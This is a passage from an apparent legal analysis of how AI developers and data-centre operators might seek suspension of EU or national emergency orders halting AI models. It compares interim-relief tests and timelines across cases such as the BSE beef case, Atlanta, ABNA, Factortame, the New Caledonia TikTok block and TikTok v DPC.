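| An unreleased model caused an incident, and independent experts think the banned model could do the same | Beef | Poor |
| Tests of the banned model show a dangerous ability, but nobody has come to harm | Pfizer and Alpharma | Poor for a full suspension, better for a partial one |
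| A general forecast, without tests of the banned model | None | Fair |
| A known risk of an older model, without new evidence | Artegodan and Du Pont | Fair, but a suspension might not survive an appeal |
| Missing documents, without a specific danger | Amazon | Fair, because a ban is so much harsher than Amazon's duty |

### Partial and conditional relief

A judge unwilling to suspend the whole order can use Article 279 TFEU to suspend part of it or attach conditions. The first judge in the Amazon case suspended the duty to publish the archive but left the duty to compile it in place.

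For a frontier lab, the most natural dividing line is between developing a model and releasing it. Suppose the Commission ordered a lab to stop both training and selling a model, and the order survived the objection that the AI Act does not give the Commission such broad powers. The judge could let training continue on sealed servers and keep the ban on release. The reversal test would then cause little difficulty whichever side won, because the lab would have a finished model ready to sell if it won, and nobody outside the lab would have used the model if it lost.

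One objection is that the containment might fail, as it did in the summer of 2026. Britain had a similar problem in the beef case. As a fallback, it asked the Court to allow exports of meat from cattle in a quality scheme with strict rules on feed and no BSE in the herd, and exports of cattle born after 1 May 1996. The judges also refused this request, because nobody could reliably tell the safe meat from the rest. Britain could not trace the herd of origin of 11,000 infected animals, and in September 1995 inspectors had found that 48% of slaughterhouses did not fully comply with the safety rules.

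A lab would therefore need to show that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. It could open its logs to an auditor and accept a duty to stop training after any unexplained network connection. A lab with a record of unreported incidents would struggle to make such an offer credible.

The Commission's handling of the beef case is a useful example of how to set conditions. Eighteen days after Britain applied to the Court, the Commission lifted the ban on bull semen, which scientists considered safe. It also agreed to allow gelatin and tallow, but only from approved plants that used a prescribed process and labelled their products. Those exports could resume only after EU inspectors had visited and the Commission had set a date. A judge could use a similar sequence for an AI model. The lab would first switch off the model's internet access, and outside testers would confirm that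 the dangerous function no longer works. Existing business customers would then get access before anyone else.

Some steps should stay off limits during a suspension, above all publishing the model's weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The applicant in *Antonissen* (1997) sought an advance on damages. According to BAILII, a free legal database, the Court of Justice reserved such advances for cases with a particularly strong legal basis and undeniable urgency, partly because the money might be impossible to recover. The same caution would apply even more strongly to weights.

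During the appeal, Amazon asked for 28 days to get the archive online if the Commission won. The Vice-President refused because Amazon had not asked for this in its original application. A lab should therefore include its fallback requests from the start, asking for a full suspension first and, failing that, for lesser relief such as a few extra weeks for customers to move their data.

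## When may a national court suspend a halt that rests on EU law?

A national authority may enforce a halt that the Commission has decided on. For example, the Commission might bar a model from the EU market, and a German regulator might then order a data centre to stop running it. The operator could challenge the regulator's order in a German court, but that court could not settle a claim that the Commission's decision itself is unlawful.

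That rule comes from *Foto-Frost* (1987), a German customs case. The Court of Justice held that national courts may find an EU act valid but not invalid, since otherwise the same ban might apply in France and not in Poland. A judge who doubts an act's validity must instead ask the Court for a preliminary ruling, which often takes more than a year. *Foto-Frost* left open whether the judge could protect the company in the meantime.

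### Sugar and bananas

The European Court of Justice answered that question in two German disputes. The first was *Zuckerfabrik Süderdithmarschen AG v Hauptzollamt Itzehoe* (1991), in which sugar producers challenged a special levy meant to cover losses in the EU's sugar sector. German customs offices collected the levy under an EU regulation, and the finance courts in Hamburg and Düsseldorf referred the dispute to the Court.

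The Court of Justice held that a national judge may suspend a national measure based on an EU regulation while the regulation's validity is in doubt. Companies have a right to contest EU regulations through national courts, and that right would protect them much less if they had to obey the regulation until the Court ruled. The Court can also suspend an EU act when someone challenges it directly, so national judges need a similar power for the system to be coherent. The Court upheld the levy, so the sugar producers lost their case.

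In the European Court of Justice's *Atlanta Fruchthandelsgesellschaft mbH and others v Bundesamt für Ernährung und Forstwirtschaft* (1995), eighteen companies in the Atlanta group wanted more than a suspension. In July 1993 the EU had replaced national rules on banana imports with a common quota of two million tonnes a year. Importers paid 100 ecus a tonne on Latin American and other non-EU bananas within the quota and 850 ecus outside it. The companies thought their share of the quota was too small. Suspending the decision on their share would not have let them import more bananas, so they asked the administrative court in Frankfurt to order additional import licences.

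The Frankfurt court granted the licences for November and December 1993. In return, the companies had to leave the same amount of their 1994 licences unused until the Court of Justice ruled. If they lost, the extra bananas would count against the following year's quota.

The Court of Justice agreed with Atlanta that national judges can order positive measures of this kind, on the same conditions as a suspension. On the same day, it also upheld the banana regulation that Atlanta had challenged.

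### The conditions

The national judge must first have *serious doubts* about the validity of the EU act. The judge must explain in the decision why the Court of Justice should find the act invalid, not merely refer the question to it. This looks stricter than the General Court's own test, which requires only one argument of reasonable substance. The judge must also allow for the EU institutions' discretion in the field, so here too a lab would do better to challenge the Commission's powers than its assessment of the danger.

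Second, the judge must refer the question of the EU act's validity to the Court of Justice, unless the Court is already considering it. Elmer (1997), who advised the Court as an advocate general, explains in *Opinion of Advocate General Elmer* that a judge who suspends a national measure is provisionally setting EU law aside, and that without a reference the Court might never decide whether that was right. He also urged national judges to use the power "with care and restraint". The relief must end if the Court finds no grounds to invalidate the EU act.

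Third, the applicant must face serious and irreparable harm that would occur before the Court of Justice can answer. The national judge applies the same standard as the EU courts, so lost money is normally not enough. But the judge must also consider the applicant's particular circumstances. The long wait for an answer can strengthen a small company's case, since a business might survive six months without its main product but not twenty.

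Fourth, the judge must take account of the EU's interest. The judge must first ask whether the EU act would lose all effect if the authorities did not apply it immediately. The judge must then consider what would happen if many other courts granted similar relief, and what distinguishes this applicant from others in the industry. If a suspension could cost the EU money, the judge must be able to demand security, such as a deposit. Security works well for a sugar levy but would do little for people harmed by a dangerous model.

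Finally, the national judge must respect what the EU courts have already decided. If they have dismissed a challenge to the act, the judge can grant relief only on different legal grounds. The judge must also take account of their earlier rulings on interim relief. In June 1993, the Court of Justice refused to let Germany go on importing bananas duty-free while it challenged the regulation. National courts then had to accept the Court's findings about harm to the industry, unless an importer could show that its own situation was different. They also had to respect the Court's view of how the EU's interest compared with the industry's. A lab that brings a poorly prepared application to the EU courts could therefore make it harder for its resellers to get relief in national courts across the EU.

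### Does the judge have to hear the Commission?

The European Court of Justice's *Krüger GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (1997) concerned export subsidies for the skimmed milk in an instant cappuccino. Krüger had received DM 89,411, but the customs office later concluded that the company had no right to the subsidy and demanded the money back. The finance court in Hamburg suspended the demand because it doubted whether the EU rules could treat drinks made from coffee extract worse than drinks made from coffee.

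The Commission wanted the Court of Justice to add a condition, that a national judge who is inclined to suspend must first give the EU institution behind the act a chance to comment. The Court declined. It left national judges to decide, under their own procedural rules, how to find out what the EU's interest requires. It also allowed national law to offer an appeal against the suspension. (Krüger did well in the end, since the Court interpreted the rules as covering its cappuccino, and nobody had to decide whether they were valid.)

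The Court did not require national judges to consult the Commission, but in an AI case a careful judge would probably do so, because the national authority might know little about the tests and incident reports behind the decision it was enforcing. A judge facing an urgent deadline could suspend the halt first and hear the Commission afterwards.

### How animal-feed makers met the conditions

In 2002, after the BSE crisis and a scandal over dioxins in animal feed, the EU adopted a directive that required manufacturers to print the percentage of each ingredient on feed bags, with a tolerance of 15%. Customers could also demand the exact percentages. English manufacturers objected that this would reveal their recipes to competitors.

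On 6 October 2003, Mr Justice Davis in the English High Court suspended the parts of the English regulations that required percentages. Mondaq's *EU Requirement to List Ingredients of Animal Feed Stuffs* (2004) describes this as an unprecedented step for an English judge and explains how he applied the conditions:

- He had serious doubts about the directive because the EU's own commissioner had told the European Parliament that exact quantities "have a commercial value but are not linked to health protection".
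- He found irreparable harm because some of the companies might not survive and all of them could permanently lose market share.
- He accepted that public health normally comes before business interests, but doubted that the percentages protected anyone's health.
- He suspended no more than necessary, so the companies still had to name their ingredients in descending order of weight.

The suspension was also easier to justify because the English rules had not yet taken effect, so it kept things as they were. A lab or data centre under a halt order would be asking a judge to let it restart what the order had stopped. It would also need a Commission official to have made a similarly helpful statement about the model, which seems unlikely in the same month as an emergency order.

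Italy's highest administrative court suspended the Italian version of the rules too. The European Court of Justice decided the English, Italian and Dutch cases together in *Fratelli Martini & Cargill* (2005), usually called *ABNA* after the first English company. It struck down the duty to reveal exact percentages as disproportionate, but upheld the duty to print approximate ones. By then the English manufacturers had been protected for 26 months, partly from a rule that the Court found lawful.

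In *ABNA*, the European Court of Justice (2005) also ruled that authorities in one member state may not stop enforcing a directive because a court in another has suspended it, since only a court can decide whether the conditions for relief exist. If a judge in Frankfurt suspended an order against one data centre, regulators in Dublin and Amsterdam would have to continue enforcing the Commission's decision until their own courts stopped them. A company with operations across Europe might therefore need a separate application in each country. By contrast, if the General Court suspended the Commission's decision itself, the suspension would apply throughout the EU.

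### Companies that should have sued in Luxembourg

A company that could undoubtedly have challenged a Commission decision directly in the EU courts, but let the deadline pass, cannot later contest its validity in a national court. The Court of Justice established this rule in *TWD Deggendorf* (1994), which concerned TWD, a German textile manufacturer that had received state aid. The Commission decided that the aid was unlawful and told Germany to recover it. The German ministry sent TWD a copy of the decision and pointed out that the company could challenge it in Luxembourg. TWD did nothing until the ministry withdrew the aid, and then argued in a German court that the Commission's decision was invalid. The Court of Justice held that the German court had to treat the decision as binding.

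The rule protects legal certainty by preventing a company from ignoring the deadline and raising the same arguments years later in a national court. The Court confirmed in *Georgsmarienhütte* (2018) that a company in TWD's position cannot avoid the rule by suing in a national court before the deadline expires.

A lab that receives a Commission decision has to challenge it in the General Court within two months, plus ten days that the Court's rules add for distance. If it misses the deadline, it can no longer challenge the decision itself, but it can still complain that a national authority enforced it wrongly, for example by shutting down a model the decision doesn't cover. If the lab has sued in time, a national judge would probably prefer to wait for the General Court, especially when its President is about to rule on whether to suspend the decision.

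The Commission addressed its decision to Germany rather than TWD, but the decision was about TWD's aid. If a decision addressed to a Californian parent names the Irish subsidiary that sells the model in Europe, the subsidiary would also be unwise to assume that it can wait.

A cloud provider that rents servers to the lab is in a better position. It might be one of several companies that host the model, and it would then be doubtful whether the decision concerned it individually. That doubt helps the provider in a national court. Under *Roquette Freres v Ministre de l'Agriculture*, a 2007 case about production quotas for a sweetener, the bar applies only to companies whose right to sue in Luxembourg was clear. A French feed company had also tried to challenge the labelling directive directly, according to Mondaq, and the EU court rejected its action for lack of standing. National courts were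 therefore the right place for the feed makers to sue. A provider that is unsure of its position could bring a precautionary action in the General Court, but it would pay extra legal fees.

Ordinary customers can seldom sue in Luxembourg, so the bar does not affect them, but they usually have no national order for a court to suspend. If a German start-up loses access because the lab obeyed the Commission, no German authority has issued an order against the start-up. The start-up could sue the lab for breach of contract and argue that the Commission's decision was invalid, and the judge might refer that question. But the judge could not release the lab from a decision that the Commission had addressed to it.

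### How long does a preliminary reference take?

References to the European Court of Justice took 23.5 months on average before the average fell in 2005, according to the Court's report for that year. In the early 2020s the average was about 16 to 17 months, and a reference about an AI halt would probably take about as long under the ordinary procedure.

A national court can also ask for an *expedited* reference. The Court of Justice rarely grants such requests, and large economic losses are not enough to justify granting one. An even faster urgent procedure covers only areas such as asylum, custody and criminal justice. Expedited cases are so few that individual examples are more useful than an average.

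| Case | Subject | Procedure | Time from reference to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlanta* | Banana imports | Ordinary | 23 months |
| *Krüger* | Export subsidies | Ordinary | 21 months |
| *ABNA* (English reference) | Animal-feed labels | Ordinary | 25 months |
| *Pringle* | The eurozone's bailout fund | Expedited | 116 days |
| *Wightman* | Whether Britain could cancel its notice to leave the EU | Expedited | 68 days |

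Both expedited cases involved constitutional questions with a fixed political timetable. The Court might expedite a case about halting a model that public services depend on, but not one where the halt only cost a data centre its rental income. Even if the Court ruled as quickly as it did in *Wightman*, a 60-day halt would already have ended.

The national judge can suspend the order and send the reference on the same day, so a company does not have to wait through these periods for a suspension. It therefore has strong reason to ask for an expedited reference only if it has not won a suspension.

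### A data centre in Frankfurt

Suppose the Commission uses Article 5(3) to keep a lab's newest model off the EU market, but a reseller keeps offering it to European customers from rented servers near Frankfurt. A German authority orders the data centre's operator to disconnect the servers, and the operator asks the Frankfurt administrative court to suspend that order. The Commission's decision does not mention the operator, so the TWD rule probably does not bar the operator's challenge.

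The operator's lawyers first have to choose between challenging the German order under national rules, which may be easier to satisfy, and challenging Article 5(3) under the EU conditions. Tobacco companies fought over this choice in the House of Lords case *Regina v. Sec. of State for Health and Ors* (2000), arguing that domestic law alone should determine whether an English judge could grant interim relief. If the operator has good national arguments, it should present those first and keep the challenge to Article 5(3) as a fallback.

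Under the EU conditions, the operator has a decent legal case, since a judge could have serious doubts about whether the Commission had the power to create Article 5(3). Urgency is harder to establish, because lost rent is a financial loss and the operator can probably lease the servers to someone else. It would need to show more serious harm, for example that the reseller is its only large tenant and its lenders will call in their loans.

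A national court would probably refuse to suspend the Commission's ban because of the EU's interest. A model running in Frankfurt can serve customers in all 27 member states, so a single suspension could undo much of the ban. The extra banana licences covered two months, and the Frankfurt court could deduct them from the next year's imports, but a cyberattack made possible by a suspension could not be offset later.

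The judge might still grant narrower relief. The English High Court did so in *Newby Foods Ltd, R (on the application of) v Food Standards Agency* (Edwards-Stuart, 2013), a food-safety case about the interpretation of an EU regulation rather than its validity. Newby Foods removed the remaining meat from bones by rubbing them together. Britain's food regulator had imposed a moratorium in April 2012, after the Commission took the view that the product was not ordinary meat. In July 2013 the court provisionally allowed production from pork and poultry, and the sale of 51 tonnes of frozen lamb as pet food. It did not allow new production from lamb, because of concerns about BSE.

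Edwards-Stuart also gave the Commission 14 days to say whether it wanted to oppose the relief. The Commission did oppose it, arguing that other member states might block British products. The judge found little evidence of this, since inspectors had seen similar labelling problems in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands without other states blocking those countries' products. He gave most weight to the fact that the company would almost certainly go out of business before the Court of Justice could answer. He confirmed the relief on 24 October 2013, 90 days after his provisional ruling, although he had let pork and poultry production resume in August. A year later the Court of Justice agreed with the Commission about the meat.

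A Frankfurt judge could divide the model's uses in a similar way, for example by letting the operator keep the servers running for customers outside the EU. The judge could also invite the Commission to comment within days.

Even if the operator won completely, the judge would suspend only the German order to disconnect the servers. The Commission's decision would still bind the lab, which would have to keep the model off the European market until the General Court suspended or annulled that decision.

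## How do national courts treat emergency orders made under national powers?

A national authority can also stop an AI service without a Commission decision. A data protection regulator might forbid a lab from processing its users' personal data, or a prime minister might block an app during riots. Courts then normally apply national rules on interim relief, which differ widely. In Germany, a company can sometimes suspend an order just by objecting to it. In France, a judge can refuse relief within a week without considering whether the order was lawful.

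### The minimum that EU law requires

EU law limits how strict the national rules can be when a company relies on a right under EU law. The starting point is the European Court of Justice's *The Queen v Secretary of State for Transport, ex parte Factortame* (1990). In 1988 the United Kingdom tightened its rules for registering fishing boats because it thought foreign owners were using the British flag to take its fishing quotas. Companies with mostly Spanish directors and shareholders had 95 boats that failed the new test and would lose the right to fish on 1 April 1989. An English court suspended the new rules for them on 10 March. The Court of Appeal reversed this 12 days later because English courts had no power to suspend an Act of Parliament. The House of Lords agreed, although it accepted that the companies faced irreparable damage.

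The Court of Justice answered the House of Lords on 19 June 1990, after 13 months, that a judge must set aside a national rule if it is the only obstacle to interim relief. The Commission got a result much faster by suing the United Kingdom. It applied for an interim order in August 1989, and the Court's President granted one against the nationality rules 67 days later. A lab under a national ban could ask the Commission to do the same, but the Commission decides for itself whether to sue a member state.

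*Unibet* (2007) concerned a betting company that wanted to advertise in Sweden despite a ban. The Court of Justice held that a national court must be able to grant interim relief when the final judgment would not be fully effective without it. National law sets the conditions, but they must be no less favourable than those for similar domestic claims and must not make protection practically impossible. The Court also held that a company has no effective remedy if it must break the law and face penalties to reach a judge. A lab that thinks a national ban is unlawful should therefore be able to challenge it without first defying it.

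The newest of these rulings, the European Court of Justice's *‘Ati-19’ EOOD v Nachalnik na otdel ‘Operativni deynosti’* (2025), arose from an inspection of a fast-food restaurant in Blagoevgrad, Bulgaria. On 3 August 2023, undercover tax inspectors bought about €8 of food and drink there and got no receipt. They then found about €126 more in the till than the recorded sales explained. The tax authority fined the company about €500 and ordered the premises sealed for 14 days from 21 September, whether or not the company had gone to court by then.

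The company missed the three-day deadline for challenging the immediate enforcement, so it asked for a suspension instead. Under Bulgarian procedure, the judge could consider only whether the closure would cause the company serious damage, not whether the tax authority had been right to order it.

On 3 July 2025 the Court of Justice held that such a limited review breaches the right to an effective remedy. The judge must weigh the public and private interests and examine, at least summarily, whether the measure is lawful. Otherwise a judge might have to leave a manifestly unlawful closure in force. A judge who cannot interpret national procedure to allow this check must disregard the rule that prevents it. The dispute concerned a two-week closure, and the Court answered more than 21 months after the Bulgarian court had asked.

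The ruling formally covers only closures that enforce VAT rules and amount to a criminal penalty. But the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter applies whenever a national authority implements EU law. A lab could therefore use the same reasoning against an order under the AI Act or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. If a government blocks a chatbot under its own public-order law, the lab must first identify an EU right that the block restricts. An Irish subsidiary that sells to French customers could invoke the freedom to provide services across the EU, but a company based only in California could not.

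### Fast procedures in four countries

| Procedure | What the company must show | Usual time | Does the order bind in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: 48-hour procedure | Urgency that calls for a judge almost at once, and a serious and manifestly unlawful interference with a fundamental freedom | 48 hours by law, sometimes longer | Yes |
| France: ordinary suspension | Urgency, and a serious doubt about the order's lawfulness | A few weeks | Yes |
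| Germany: section 80(5) of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure | Its interest in waiting outweighs the public interest in immediate enforcement | Weeks or months, days in extreme cases | Only if a statute or the authority has made the order immediately enforceable |
| Belgium: extreme urgency | A serious legal argument, and harm that an ordinary suspension would come too late to prevent | Days or a few weeks | Yes |
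| Ireland: stay from the High Court | A strong case, if the order protects the public, and a greater risk of injustice without the stay | Months, but a temporary stay can come within days | Yes, unless a statute suspends it |

France's 48-hour procedure is faster than its ordinary one, and French courts count the freedom to run a business among the fundamental freedoms it protects. But the company must show that the order is manifestly unlawful, which is difficult if the dispute is about what a model can do. The ordinary procedure requires only serious doubt about the order's legality, although the company must also bring a main action. A company that fails in the 48-hour procedure can still try the ordinary one.

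Under German law, unlike EU law, an objection or lawsuit normally suspends an order. In an emergency, the authority would declare its order immediately enforceable and would usually have to explain in writing why the public cannot wait. The company can then ask the administrative court to restore the suspension. The judge makes a summary assessment of the main case. If the order is clearly unlawful, the company wins, because the public has no legitimate interest in enforcing it. If the order is clearly lawful, the company normally loses. If the outcome is open, the judge weighs the consequences.

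Germany may therefore be the best of the four countries for a large lab with a strong legal argument, since the lab does not have to prove serious and irreparable harm as a separate condition. However, a German regulator enforcing EU law may have to make its order immediately enforceable. In *Commission v Germany* (1990), German wine growers had objected to orders to distil surplus table wine, which suspended the orders. The Court of Justice held that Germany should have made the orders immediately enforceable.

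German proceedings can also be slow. In September 2016 Hamburg's data protection commissioner ordered Facebook, with immediate effect, to stop using German WhatsApp users' data without their consent. The administrative court did not rule until April 2017, when it refused to suspend the order, and the appeal court agreed in early 2018. A judge who needs more time can issue a short holding order, much like the provisional order Facebook later obtained from the General Court.

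In Belgium, a company can ask the Council of State, the highest administrative court, to suspend an emergency order. The company has to apply quickly, because waiting several weeks weakens its claim that the matter is extremely urgent. Even when the legal argument is serious, the judges may refuse to suspend the order if the damage to the public would clearly outweigh the benefit of suspending it.

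### France blocks TikTok

Riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, on 13 May 2024. The next day the French prime minister decided to block TikTok there, and the local telecoms operator cut access on 15 May. On 17 May, two associations and three individuals asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the block under the 48-hour procedure. The Conseil d'État's *Décision n° 494320* (2024) records that the judge heard them on 21 May and refused on 23 May, six days after they filed. By then six people had died and more than 170 had been injured.

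The judge refused because the applicants had not shown urgency. They had argued that blocking a social network interferes so seriously with free expression that a court should presume urgency. He answered that interference with a fundamental freedom does not by itself establish urgency. The applicants could still use every other social network, the press, television and radio. The government had promised to lift the block as soon as the unrest ended, and claimed that the block had already helped to calm the situation. The judge did not decide whether the block was lawful.

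A company in TikTok's position might have done better than the associations and individuals who applied. The Conseil d'État's own summary, *TikTok in New Caledonia*, explains that applicants must show immediate and concrete consequences for themselves. These applicants could not, whereas a company that has lost all its users in a territory can produce figures. But the judge must also consider the public interest when assessing urgency, so the company could still lose on public order grounds.

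After *Ati-19*, a lab might argue that a French judge may no longer refuse relief without examining whether the order is lawful. This argument is probably weak, because French law allows the judge to examine lawfulness, which Bulgarian law did not, and the EU courts themselves often decide on urgency alone.

The government ended the block on 29 May, two weeks after it began. La Quadrature du Net, one of the applicants, complains in *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* that access returned more than 24 hours after the state of emergency ended, despite the promise that had helped the government win in court.

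The applicants then won the main case. In the Conseil d'État's *Ligue des droits de l'homme, La Quadrature du Net* (2025), decided on 1 April 2025, the court accepted that the prime minister could block a social network in exceptional circumstances, even though the law on states of emergency provides for such blocks only against terrorist content. But a complete block is lawful only under these conditions:

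- It is indispensable for dealing with the emergency.
- No less restrictive technical measure is immediately available.
- It lasts no longer than the authorities need to find and introduce such a measure.

The prime minister had blocked all of TikTok for as long as the unrest continued, whether or not alternatives were available. The court mentioned switching off certain functions as one alternative, and annulled the decision as disproportionate.

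The missing end date therefore had opposite effects in the two rulings. In 2024 the government's promise to lift the block when the riots stopped made it look temporary, which counted against a finding of urgency. In 2025 the same arrangement made the block unlawful, because it lasted as long as the riots rather than only until a milder measure could be found. The applicants won the second ruling about ten months after the block had ended, along with €3,000 for each group's costs.

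If a French order took a chatbot offline "until the risk has passed", the lab could cite the 2025 ruling to challenge it and ask what the authorities are doing to find a milder measure and how long they need. A government aware of the ruling would probably set a short deadline and explain in writing why switching off a single function would not work.

### Theatres, shops and a curfew

During the pandemic, governments closed whole industries within days, and judges had to review the closures almost as quickly. A Belgian decree of 23 December 2021 closed theatres and cinemas from 26 December, while restaurants and bars stayed open until 11 pm. On 28 December, in extreme urgency proceedings, the Council of State suspended the closure of theatres because the government had not adequately explained why they were dangerous enough to require it. The government soon let cinemas reopen as well.

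France's Conseil d'État had refused to reopen theatres and cinemas a year earlier, on 23 December 2020. The judge accepted that the closure seriously interfered with several freedoms, but thought the high level of infections justified it at that moment. The two courts may simply have disagreed, but the evidence also differed. The French government could point to a general policy of reducing contact while the virus was spreading widely, whereas the Belgian government had singled out one sector without explaining why.

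In April 2020 Bavaria let most shops reopen only if their sales area was no larger than 800 square metres, but exempted bookshops, bicycle shops and car dealers. A department store challenged the rule, and on 27 April the Bavarian administrative appeal court found that it breached the right to equal treatment. The court still left the rule in force because of the pandemic and because the rule was due to expire on 3 May, so the store stayed closed.

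The Dutch curfew case shows that a court victory against an emergency order can be short-lived. The government introduced the curfew on 23 January 2021 under an emergency law that allowed it to act without parliament's prior approval. A campaign group challenged it in urgent civil proceedings, and on 16 February a judge in The Hague ordered the state to lift it immediately. In her view, the law was meant for emergencies that leave no time, such as a breached dyke, and the government had long been discussing a curfew.

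The state appealed the same day. The appeal court held a hearing that evening and suspended the ruling before the curfew was due to begin at 9 pm, so the curfew continued without interruption. Within three days, Parliament passed a new law as a basis for the curfew. On 26 February the appeal court overturned the first ruling, partly because new variants of the virus had made the matter more urgent, and the Dutch Supreme Court agreed in March 2022.

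A lab that wins in the first court should therefore expect the authority to ask an appeal court to reinstate the halt within hours. The lab would have to keep its lawyers available and warn customers that they might lose access again. It might wait for the first appeal ruling before restoring a service that hospitals or banks depend on.

### TikTok wins time in Ireland

Ireland matters because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there and the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), leads most privacy cases against them. On 30 April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for letting staff in China access European users' data without adequate safeguards, and ordered the company to stop the transfers within six months.

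TikTok sued on 27 May. The lawsuit automatically suspended the fine, but not the order to stop the transfers. Nine days later the High Court granted a temporary stay, or suspension. *TikTok wins temporary reprieve on suspension of data transfers from EU* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the stay was to last until a hearing in October. After four days of argument, Mr Justice Mulcahy extended it on 13 November, 170 days after TikTok sued.

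The parties in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* first argued about which test applied. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) wanted the EU conditions because other European regulators had reviewed its decision and the order applied across Europe. Mulcahy (2025) rejected this because TikTok was challenging an Irish authority's decision and could not have brought the case in Luxembourg. He therefore applied the test from *Okunade*, a 2012 deportation case. Under that test, the applicant needs an arguable case, and the judge then asks which outcome carries the lower risk of injustice, giving due weight to the authority's decision.

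The DPC accepted that TikTok had an arguable case, so the dispute was about harm. TikTok said it would have to spend billions of euros reorganising its business and might not get the money back. Mulcahy classified almost all of this as financial loss, including the loss of experienced staff. He did not count the effects on employees and their families as harm to TikTok, though he thought they might matter when he weighed the interests.

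The EU courts in Luxembourg would usually have refused interim relief because of that classification. Mulcahy held that damages were still an inadequate remedy, because TikTok might have great difficulty winning them and because nobody could calculate the full loss in such a fast-moving market. The EU courts accept only the second reason, as the Pilkington case shows. A lab that expects to win an annulment but not damages would therefore have a better chance of proving harm in Dublin.

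TikTok's evidence was also much better than ByteDance's was in the gatekeeper case. TikTok staff explained what the company would have to change, two professors confirmed the technical points, and an outside expert checked the financial forecasts. Irish Legal News' *High Court* quotes the judge's conclusion that "the evidence of loss is robust".

The public interest was still substantial, since TikTok had 159 million monthly users in the European Economic Area and many of them were young. Mulcahy nevertheless decided that a short stay with conditions carried the lower risk of injustice. He relied on several features of the case:

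- **Pace:** The DPC's inquiry had lasted more than three and a half years, and the DPC had then given TikTok six months to comply. It had not used the urgent procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR.
- **Type of finding:** The DPC had found that TikTok failed to prove that the data were adequately protected in China. It had not found that they were unprotected.
- **Age of the facts:** The finding covered the period up to May 2023, and TikTok had since added safeguards.
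- **Length of the stay:** The court could hear the main case in March 2026.

The DPC cited the Amazon order, in which the EU's interest had outweighed proven harm. Mulcahy replied that a suspension in that case would have delayed the full effect of a new law, but the GDPR would keep working normally if one company got a few more months.

He also refused to consider an expert statement that defended the order with reasons the DPC had not used in its decision. This approach could help a lab considerably, because an authority that acts overnight may find better reasons a week later but could not use them to keep its original order in force. It would have to issue a new order, which would at least give the lab a chance to respond.

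### The Irish Supreme Court raises the threshold

The DPC appealed, and on 30 April 2026 the Supreme Court let the stay continue but made future stays harder to get. It agreed that Irish law sets the test. According to Irish Legal News' *Test for interim stays on regulatory decisions of general effect reformulated*, the judges thought this so clear that they declined to refer a question to the Court of Justice.

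Mr Justice Murray then set out a stricter version of *Okunade* for orders that protect large numbers of people. The law firm Matheson's *Raising the bar* lists seven steps. Most importantly, the company now needs a strong case, meaning one "likely to succeed at trial", except in the most unusual circumstances. A stay should rarely be available if it would endanger the people whom the law protects. Money spent complying with an order, even an unlawful one, is normally a cost of doing business in a regulated industry. To get a stay, the company must show something more, such as a clear and substantial disproportion between its own loss and the damage to the public interest. ByrneWallace Shields' *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial* quotes Murray calling such a stay "wholly exceptional".

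TikTok kept its stay because the High Court had already heard the main case in March, so the Supreme Court saw little point in deciding whether TikTok's case was strong. Murray thought the stay had been justified if the case was strong, because the risk to users was not significant and the effect on TikTok would have been "immense". By the date of this ruling, the temporary and full stays had protected TikTok for 329 days.

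The stay also had a much wider effect than most national rulings. The DPC's order covered users throughout the European Economic Area, so one court in Dublin kept the transfers legal for all of them. If the DPC ordered a lab with an Irish headquarters to stop processing European users' data, a stay from an Irish court could keep the lab's entire European service online.

But a lab would now struggle to meet the Irish test. An emergency order would take effect at once, not after six months, and the authority would have issued it to protect the public from something worse than a privacy breach. The lab would probably need to show a clear legal error, and the judge would want to know how soon the court could hear the main case.

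### Two AI disputes that judges did not have to decide

The best-known national order against an AI company lasted 29 days, and no judge ruled on it in that time. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

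The Garante published a list of conditions on 11 April. OpenAI gave users more information, added a form for objecting to the use of their data for training and introduced an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. A court might have suspended the order before then, but OpenAI would have had to argue in public that it could lawfully train on Italians' data, and it would still have needed the Garante's goodwill afterwards. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal. That dispute is over a fine, so it is little guide to how an Italian judge would treat an order that takes a service offline.

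The other dispute, over training, began in August 2024, when the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed on 8 August to suspend the processing, and the case ended in early September when X made the commitment permanent. Here the regulator went to court first, using a provision of Irish law for urgent cases. X could keep training Grok on other data, so the dispute did not stop the model's development.

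Both companies settled, and many labs would probably do the same. If a regulator wants something the lab can deliver in a few weeks, such as an age check or a filter, negotiating may well be faster than suing. A lab would have more reason to sue if the regulator asked for something it could not provide, such as proof that a model will never behave dangerously.

### Why some applicants won

| Order | Measured from | Ruling on suspension | Days | What happened next |
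|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok block, New Caledonia | Application, 17 May 2024 | Refused, 23 May 2024 | 6 | Block lifted after 6 more days, annulled in April 2025 |
| Theatre closure, Belgium | Decree, 23 December 2021 | Suspended, 28 December 2021 | 5 | Cinemas reopened too |
| Curfew, Netherlands | Start of the curfew, 23 January 2021 | Lifted by the court, 16 February 2021 | 24 | Restored the same day and upheld on appeal |
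| Data transfers to China, Ireland | Lawsuit, 27 May 2025 | Temporary stay, 5 June 2025; full stay, 13 November 2025 | 9 and 170 | Supreme Court let the stay continue |
| Use of WhatsApp data, Germany | Order, September 2016 | Ban left in force, April 2017 | About 210 | Refusal upheld in 2018 |

These cases are too few and too different to support firm rules, and most did not involve a dangerous product. Still, applicants did best when the authority had justified its order poorly. The Belgian government could not say why theatres were more dangerous than restaurants. The DPC had explained its order at length, but its reasons described a failure of proof rather than an immediate danger. A halt order that a ministry drafts overnight may well have thin reasons, so the lab should compare them closely with what the order forbids.

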